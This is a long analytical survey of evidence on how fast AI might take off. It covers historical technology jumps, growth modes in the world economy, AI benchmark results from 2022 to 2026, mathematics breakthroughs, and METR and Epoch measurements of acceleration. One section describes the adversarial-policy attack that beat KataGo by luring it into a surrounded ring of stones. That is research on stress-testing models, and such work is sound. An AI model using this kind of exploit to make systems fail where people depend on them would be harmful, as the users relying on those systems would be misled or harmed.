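The 32% is best read as a loose upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even these trends each averaged only about one robust jump of a century or more per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade. Nine of the ten jumps came after 1850, so the rate for modern technology is probably higher. Though rare, these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the 38 trends.

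Jumps of a century are also much larger than the ones at issue in the AI debate. Davidson and Houlden considered at most ten years of AI progress in one year. That would put AI nine years ahead of its trend, which is too little to count as a jump by AI Impacts' method but enough to overwhelm most plans for controlling the technology. So the AI Impacts study is good evidence that enormous jumps are rare, but it provides hardly any evidence about jumps of two or five years, which could matter just as much in a field that moves this fast.

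Trends in features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. These jumps happened because someone paid for an extreme feature that was of little use to anyone else. This mildly supports Christiano's view, since AI companies compete on abilities that customers want.

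The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a less comforting example. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the fastest liners, which first averaged 30 miles per hour in 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes became faster and flew further without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing at about four times the speed of the best liner.

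An AI that becomes faster and cheaper every year but can't yet finish a long research project could cause a jump in the same way. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump. Grace argues that someone watching the trends could have predicted it, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes but couldn't cross an ocean until they were very fast.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them this happened at least once at the same time as a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a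 reason to expect continued fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

### How long AI took to pass people before 2022

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. The best chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is famous as a breakthrough, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend. (The trend itself covered just two years, so this is weak evidence.)

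AI Impacts also estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best humans:

| Task | Beginner level | Beyond the best humans | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006 as the end date for chess because the program Rybka reached an Elo rating of 2902 that year, higher than any person had achieved as of 2020. It doesn't use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. The first complete chess program had a rating of about 800, so programs gained about 43 points a year until they passed the best humans. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a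 year. The early ratings are unreliable, but there is no sign that chess programs started improving much faster once they reached human level.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) treats AlphaGo's May 2017 victory over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, as the end of the crossing. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. AI took thirty years to cross the human range in Go but improved rapidly at the end, so the average pace over the whole period is a poor guide to the final pace.

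The three-year figure for images is partly due to a very low bar for the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) asked five people to name what was in the pictures, with five guesses for each, and the median person got 81% right. AlexNet got about 85%. The best human was the better of two people who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. That person got 94.9% right, and a network beat that in 2015 with 95.5%.

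People don't spend years learning to sort ImageNet pictures, but the best chess players start as children and compete with millions of others. In a single game, a player at the human record rating of 2882 would be favored by about 160,000 to one over a beginner rated 800. If people trained for ImageNet as they do for chess, AI might have needed much longer to pass the best of them. The time AI takes to pass the best people also depends on where the count starts. Counted from the first attempts, image recognition took at least 17 years, including at least 14 to reach the level of an untrained person, while chess programs played like beginners from the start.

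So these cases do not support the idea that the human range is always so narrow that AI passes through it quickly. How long AI takes depends on how much people's ability at the task varies and on how hard developers are working on it at the time.

### Earlier accelerations of the world economy

World output grew very slowly for most of history and then much faster. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and later ones have taken 20 years or more.

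Some researchers see this as one long acceleration, in which a larger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted such a model, with random shocks, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman regards that as impossible, but he takes the model's good fit to the past seriously. However, the model fits worst in the most important periods, underestimating growth in the nineteenth century and overestimating it since 1990. Such extrapolations also have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, half in jest, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead roughly halved since peaking in 1968.

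Hanson sees a few separate periods, or "growth modes", each with its own steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that three of them fit the record well:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

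The economy doubled about 240 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. An earlier shift, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the hunting economy, brought a speed-up of about the same size. If another shift brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two weeks.

The calculation is fragile. In another version of the model, which adds a mode and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's preferred version also implies that growth should now be speeding up gradually toward one doubling every 6.3 years, but it has slowed.

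Hanson's model is still useful for considering how abrupt a new mode would be. Farming and hunting needed the same land and workers, so farming mostly replaced hunting, and the change was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the change to industry more gradual. People disagree about which of these transitions AI will resemble. Christiano expects people and AI to complement each other, but one commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* thought the effect would be small enough to ignore.

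Both readings of history rely on poor data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth accelerated steadily over a long period before the Industrial Revolution, and argued that the Industrial Revolution could equally have been a single change. Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but replied that a model with three separate growth modes has more adjustable parameters and still poorly fits the period since 1500, which has the best data.

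In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that another great acceleration is plausible on either view. The two views differ in how much warning there would be. A continuous acceleration would show in the growth figures beforehand, while a new mode can grow quickly inside the old economy for a long time while remaining too small to affect the total.

Kokotajlo generalized Christiano's test for a fast takeoff by checking whether world output has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. This has apparently happened twice. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, and had probably never doubled within 24,000 years before that. A fast takeoff would therefore have some precedent, but both cases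 come from the period for which Garfinkel found the data least reliable. The Industrial Revolution, for which the records are much better, was gradual by this test.

### Christiano's test in 2026

The world economy shows neither a fast nor a gradual takeoff so far. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's October figures of 3.5% growth in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and a forecast 3.4% in 2027. Christiano's four-year doubling would require average growth of 19% a year.

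AI is already affecting these numbers, mostly through construction. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that AI investment has offset much of the damage from high oil prices. The gains have gone especially to countries that make the hardware, and the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% this year. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) notes that the money is going into chips, data centres and power stations before any widespread improvement in productivity. A country can grow quickly by selling AI chips even if the AI that runs on them does little useful work.

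Use of AI is spreading slowly. About 25% of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not directly comparable. The survey also counts a business that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has reorganised around it. Employers announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

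Even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain can be lost before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The formula for partly automated projects shows how this could happen. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, releases rise by 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it.

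Slow diffusion of this kind fits a gradual takeoff. Companies took a long time to reorganise around steam engines, electric motors and computers, and growth sometimes slowed while they paid for the change. AI could also spread gradually, with output rising by 5%, then 10%, then 20% a year as businesses learn to use it and it takes over more of the remaining work.

Ordinary world growth fits a fast takeoff equally well, because a lab can use its newest model for its own research before customers adopt it. If AI went from useful to far beyond human ability within six months inside one lab, most businesses would not have changed much by then, and world growth in the preceding year could easily have been 3%.

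Slow diffusion even makes a fast result on Christiano's test more likely. If the IMF's forecast for 2027 is right, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029. A one-year doubling that began before 2030 would therefore almost certainly count as fast, even if the AI behind it had improved smoothly. Growth figures would support the gradual view only if growth rose far above its usual range while AI still depended on people for much of its work.

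## From useful to superhuman on narrow tasks, 2022 to 2023

World economic growth barely changed in 2022 and 2023, but AI's results on many tasks improved very quickly. How impressive those results were depends on which people the AI was compared with, since a program can beat paid crowd workers, match a good student and still lose to a champion.

Here, a system is "useful" at a task if people would choose it for real work despite its mistakes. It reaches "expert level" if it does about as well as people trained for the task, and it is "superhuman" only if it does better than the best of them. Some of these systems, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, were products that anyone could try, while others were research results that nobody outside the laboratory could use.

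### Competition mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Each problem has one exact answer, so a computer can mark it. At the time, the best model got 6.9% right. A version of GPT-2 with 15 times as many parameters as the smallest one scored only 1.5 percentage points more. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if this trend continued, and concluded that progress would require new methods.

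They also gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and three others got 65%, 70% and 75%. An experienced olympiad contestant and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each got 90%.

Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022 with 540 billion parameters, less than 1/10^23 of the number in that extrapolation. Google had trained it on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, although asking models to write out their steps had made their answers worse in 2021. Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem; with a single attempt, Minerva scored about 34%. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that new methods were needed, but the methods arrived within 15 months.

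By August 2023 the best score was 84.3%, according to *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 alone scored 42.2%, less than Minerva scored with many attempts. A version that could write and run code scored 69.7%. In one comparison, letting the model use one piece of code per problem raised accuracy by 6.9 points over no code, and letting it run code repeatedly and correct its errors raised accuracy further. The rest of the gain, from 69.7% to 84.3%, came from telling the model to check its answers with code, then taking a vote among several attempts in which answers that had passed the check counted for more.

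GPT-4's score therefore doubled without a new, larger model. This is a small overhang of the kind that worried Yudkowsky, because much of the ability existed before anyone had found a good way to use it. But the gain came in several steps, and each version was better than the one before.

The system scored 84%, better than four of the six students and worse than the other two. That is roughly expert level for a school competition. The comparison favours the machine, which could run code and try each problem several times, and 20 problems are too few to rank people precisely. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored above the gold medallist's 90% in September 2024.

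### Tests that leak into training

Many MATH problems had been on a public website for years, so a model could have seen some of them, with solutions, during training. OpenAI also said in its GPT-4 technical report that it had deliberately included problems from MATH's training set. Training on these problems is legitimate, but it makes the result weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar problems.

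In March 2023, the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 twenty easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all ten published before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to explain unless the older problems had leaked into GPT-4's training data. Later benchmarks include measures meant to prevent this. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), for example, describes a private set of questions used to check whether models have merely adapted to the public ones.

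Leakage cannot explain all the progress on MATH. Any leaked problems were already in GPT-4's training data when it scored 42%, and the gain beyond that score came from code, checking and voting. Later models also did well on competition problems written after their training.

### The bar exam

One of the best-known results of 2023 was GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many US states must pass before they can practise. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, in about the top 10% of test-takers, and that its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, in about the bottom 10%.

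The top-10% figure probably came from the wrong comparison group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the figure matched a chart for a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher among February test-takers.

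Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would rank among other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The lower two rows depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed, because the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded the essays.

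Whichever percentile is right, GPT-4's score of 297, reported in an earlier paper, was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). Its improvement over GPT-3.5 is also still very large, since a stricter comparison group would lower both models' ranks. But percentiles exaggerate such improvements because most people's scores are close together, so a model that gains 85 points can overtake nearly all of them at once.

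The exam is also a poor test of whether a model can do a lawyer's job. It covers general principles, not the law of any one state, and half of the marks are for multiple-choice questions, which aren't part of a lawyer's work. People take it without books, while a model has been trained on an enormous amount of legal text. A law graduate who passes can usually also interview a client, notice that a document is missing and remember a case for months, but a model's pass isn't evidence that it can do these things. GPT-4 was useful to lawyers in 2023, at least for drafts that somebody checked, but its exam result doesn't show that it could replace one.

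### Medicine, programming and text labelling

Medical exams followed the same pattern. In December 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM, the basis for Med-PaLM, correctly answered 67.6% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Earlier models had scored about 50%, and the pass mark is about 60%. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023, about expert level on such questions.

Google also asked doctors to compare Med-PaLM 2's written answers to ordinary people's medical questions with answers written by other doctors. The doctors judging the answers preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. On the ninth, the model did worse because it included more inaccurate or irrelevant information, which could matter more to a patient than the other eight. Neither test involved examining anyone or following an illness over time. Google gave the model only to selected customers for testing.

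Programming contests are harder to pass from memory alone when the problems are new. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, ranked near the middle of the field in simulated Codeforces contests. It wrote a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest. In December 2023, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems in a new set of contests, compared with 25% for the original, and DeepMind estimated that it did better than 85% of contestants. That is a strong result against people who compete for fun or practice, but far below the best contestants. Both systems were research projects, and their method was too expensive for everyday programming.

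Text labelling is easier work, and the human comparison is weaker. Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli (2023) asked ChatGPT and crowd workers, people paid small amounts online for short tasks, to sort tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and opinion. They counted a label as correct if it matched the one trained research assistants had agreed on. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average and cost about a thirtieth as much. Because the assistants' labels were the standard, ChatGPT could not do better than the assistants, and the study shows only that it did better than crowd workers. The result may still have had more immediate economic importance than the bar exam result, because ChatGPT was already on sale and the comparison was with people doing the actual job.

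### Weather, drone racing and Diplomacy

Specialised systems did better than language models by the stricter standard. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in November 2023, predicts the weather up to ten days ahead. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the next six hours, then repeats the process using its own predictions. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, while the conventional forecast requires a supercomputer.

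The program that GraphCast beat was already superhuman, because people haven't calculated global forecasts by hand for a long time, so calling GraphCast superhuman tells us little about it. GraphCast also learned from decades of weather records that conventional methods had produced, and it still needed those methods to estimate the current weather. It replaced one part of forecasting that takes a lot of computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running it as an experiment in 2023.

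Drone racing allowed a much more direct comparison with humans. Swift, a system built at the University of Zurich, raced small drones through a course of gates against three champion pilots. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second faster than the best human time. It used only the drone's own camera, sensors and computer. It had learned to fly in a simulator that its designers corrected with data from real flights.

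Swift was superhuman by a small margin on this course and under these conditions. It relied on the surroundings looking much as they had in training, and it had not learned to recover from a crash. Human pilots can cope with different lighting and sometimes carry on after hitting a gate. In a 2019 contest, the best autonomous drone took about twice as long as a professional pilot, so autonomous drones took roughly three years to go from that level to surpassing human pilots.

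Cicero, which Meta published in November 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game of persuasion in which players negotiate alliances in private messages and often betray one another. It combined a language model that wrote the messages with a separate program that planned moves and predicted what others would do. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It played at least as well as a strong amateur, but did not play a match against the world's best players.

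### New algorithms

Three DeepMind systems found algorithms or mathematical objects better than any that people had found. AlphaTensor (October 2022) treated matrix multiplication as a game in which the player tries to use as few multiplications as possible. Since 1969, the best known general method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices had needed 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's method for 5-by-5 matrices from 96 multiplications to 95.

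AlphaDev (June 2023) searched for faster ways to sort very short lists of numbers. It built programs one low-level instruction at a time and received a reward for those that were correct and fast. The programs it found became part of a standard library for the programming language C++, so they were soon running on a huge number of computers. Sorting became up to 70% faster for the shortest lists but only about 1.7% faster for very long ones.

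In FunSearch (December 2023), a language model wrote many small programs, another program scored the results, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in a particular kind of eight-dimensional geometry, with no three on a line. The largest such set known before had 496. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes a successor, AlphaEvolve, which researchers tried on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on some.

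These results are superhuman in the sense that specialists had worked on the same problems and found nothing better. They also matter for AI improving AI, because matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in training. But all three systems depended on a program that could score every attempt automatically and very quickly, and a person had to choose a problem that could be scored this way and set up the search. None of the systems took over the other parts of research, and gains of a few per cent in a basic operation are far too small to start a feedback loop on their own.

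### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free Go program, was already far stronger than any professional when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began looking for its weaknesses in 2022. They trained a second program solely to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they reported that this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

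The program that beat KataGo played Go so badly that human amateurs could easily beat it. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Later training against the attack made KataGo harder to beat, but new versions of the attack still worked.

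KataGo's record was an average over games against opponents who were trying to play well, so it gave no guarantee about unusual positions that such opponents rarely create. The same could be true of a medical or legal model's excellent exam score. This is a reason not to trust such systems when someone is trying to make them fail. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to remain harmless, because a system can do a great deal before anyone finds its weakness.

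### Mathematics after 2023

At the end of 2023, AI was still worse than the best people at most of these tasks. Mathematics is the clearest example of what happened next.

In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the IMO. It solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of 609 contestants had solved. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Dong-A Ilbo, DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into this form for training. When working on a difficult problem, AlphaProof generated and solved millions of similar ones. Because Lean checked the proofs automatically, AlphaProof could practise without a person marking its work.

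A year later Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that writes its proofs in ordinary language, solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal level. Gold goes to the top twelfth of contestants, according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which reached the same level by having existing models check and revise their own proofs, using a procedure not tied to any one model. Olympiad organisers choose problems unlike known ones, so memorised solutions are of little help. But the contestants are school students with a few hours to work, and the problems all have fairly short solutions.

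In February 2026, OpenAI's model attempted First Proof, a set of research problems that leading mathematicians had recently solved but not yet published. After hearing from experts, OpenAI (2026) reported that at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years, though a good university department in the right fields could perhaps have solved many of the set within a week.

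In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best upper bound had not improved since 1984. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of hard Erdős problems only a month earlier and did not expect AI to solve it so soon. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said it was "quite a different world" from the previous December. She also complained that the model had used ideas very similar to published ones without credit.

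OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in mid-2026, with results on long-standing open problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. In September, OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid. In October, the company published 706 results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

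Later that month, on 18 October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, and the next day it produced a version that Lean could check, IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) reports. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to point a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had worked on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture for five decades before Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025, a result one colleague called "once-in-a-century" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, also announced a disproof of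 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

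The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the draft in ordinary mathematical language is more than 250,000 pages. No person can check that much, but Lean can, because its kernel, a small and comparatively simple program, verifies each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The organisations behind Lean and its main library ran several checkers and certified the proof a day after its release, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

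AI has therefore become superhuman at proving at least some kinds of theorem. Minerva was near the level of the weakest student tester, and about four years later AI solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, and Go programs took more than 30. The last part of the progress in mathematics, from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis, took only 16 months. This is stronger evidence that the human range is narrow than the results of 2022 and 2023 were.

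But weaker results came first at every stage. People following AI mathematics saw silver-medal results before gold-medal ones, gold before research problems, and less famous open problems before the most famous one. Christiano expected this pattern, although the steps were only months apart by 2026. Mathematics was also unusually favourable for AI, because computers can check proofs and no experiments are needed.

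### Simple questions that still cause errors

The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a photograph of a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly changed versions of a question.

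Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text, so a model that can reason for hours about a theorem may still misread a sign. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the models are probably more reliable on a typical easy question. Leading models also improved a lot on this test in six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

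Errors on easy steps matter for takeoff because, if uncorrected, they add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 74% of the time. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model able to prove hard theorems would have few comparable strengths outside mathematics and programming, and could still struggle to plan a wedding. It also notes that improving AI models seems to involve optimisation problems like those AI has become so good at. If so, AI research might speed up a great deal even while models remain unreliable at everyday work.

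### Whether general ability jumped

By the end of 2023, AI had reached these levels on the eleven tasks:

| Task and best system | Comparison | Level | Use in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics: GPT-4 with code | Six university students | Expert | Product |
| Bar exam: GPT-4 | Law graduates | Expert on multiple choice, lower on essays | Product |
| Medical exam questions: Med-PaLM 2 | Pass mark for doctors | Expert | Limited testing |
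| Programming contests: AlphaCode 2 | Online contestants | Expert | Research |
| Text labelling: ChatGPT | Crowd workers | Useful | Product |
| Weather: GraphCast | Best conventional forecast | Better than the best program | Experimental forecasts |
| Drone racing: Swift | Three champions | Superhuman on one course | Research |
| Diplomacy: Cicero | Online players | Strong amateur or expert | Research |
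| Matrix multiplication: AlphaTensor | Best published methods | Superhuman in particular cases | Research |
| Sorting: AlphaDev | Code written by people | Superhuman on short lists | Standard software |
| Sets of points: FunSearch | Best known example | Superhuman in one case | Research |

Four of the eleven were superhuman, or five if we count GraphCast, which beat the best existing program. Only Swift beat champions in direct competition. None of the general-purpose language models was superhuman at any of these tasks, though FunSearch used one as a component.

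Models took from months to a few years to cross these ranges of human performance. Language models went from failing the bar exam to passing it comfortably within four months, and from just above the pass mark in medicine to near expert level in five. Programming systems took 22 months to get from the middle of the field to the top 15%. The shortest times partly reflect release dates, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 months before releasing it. They also reflect how close together human scores are, and how much an exam score can rise when a model gets slightly better at each question.

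The specialised systems can't show a jump in general ability, because each could do only one thing. Swift could not forecast the weather, and AlphaTensor's training did not make Cicero better at negotiating. The success of several such systems within two years shows that the methods for building them had become powerful and widely used.

GPT-4 is a better candidate for a sudden jump, since one model improved on many exams at once. But its gains over GPT-3.5 were very uneven. By OpenAI's figures, it rose about 80 percentile points on the bar exam, 40 on the LSAT, 36 on the verbal section of the GRE, and none on the GRE writing section. On the AP English Literature exam it ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than GPT-3.5. A sudden general improvement in intelligence should have raised the writing scores too. GPT-4 looks more like a large step in a broad but uneven advance,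 and the weaker GPT-3.5 was already useful and on the market.

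## Measurements of acceleration in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the frontier labs were using their own models to write code and run experiments, so it became possible to check whether AI was speeding up AI research. Showing this requires evidence that progress has accelerated and that AI caused the acceleration. The cause is harder to establish, because the labs were also hiring people, buying chips and trying new training methods.

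### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by timing skilled people on it. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the time horizon.

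Episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. A task that takes a person that long may take the model a few minutes, or the model may fail at it.

| Model | Length of task it completes half the time | Length of task it completes 80% of the time | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | March 2022 |
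| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | March 2023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | February 2026 |

The figures for GPT-3.5 come from an older version of the tests. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every four and a half months. The 80% horizon doubled about every five months, so the gap between what a model can do half the time and what it can do 80% of the time has grown. The 80% figure matters more to a lab that wants an AI to run an experiment unsupervised.

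The recent numbers are very imprecise. METR gave a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours for Opus 4.6, and only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The tests contain few tasks that take a person more than a day, and once a model passes nearly all the long ones, METR can't tell where it would start to fail. The horizon apparently tripled in the few months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was near the bottom of its interval, the horizon grew by only a quarter.

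METR can add longer tasks, but it then has to find experts who will spend days on each one. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states the problem in its title. The measure is least useful when an acceleration would matter most, because it fails at the top of its range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

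The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. When an old benchmark saturates, harder ones can replace it.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to fix the scale by setting its score at 130. A ten-point gain therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, and even if scores rise in a straight line, each gain could have a larger effect on the world than the last.

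According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158. This 20-point gain is about 1.4 times the trend, but both scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI's estimates for older models can change with new results.

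The index had already accelerated once, before AI could have contributed much to research. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster that October. Around then, labs began to put much more effort into reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. They also began to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

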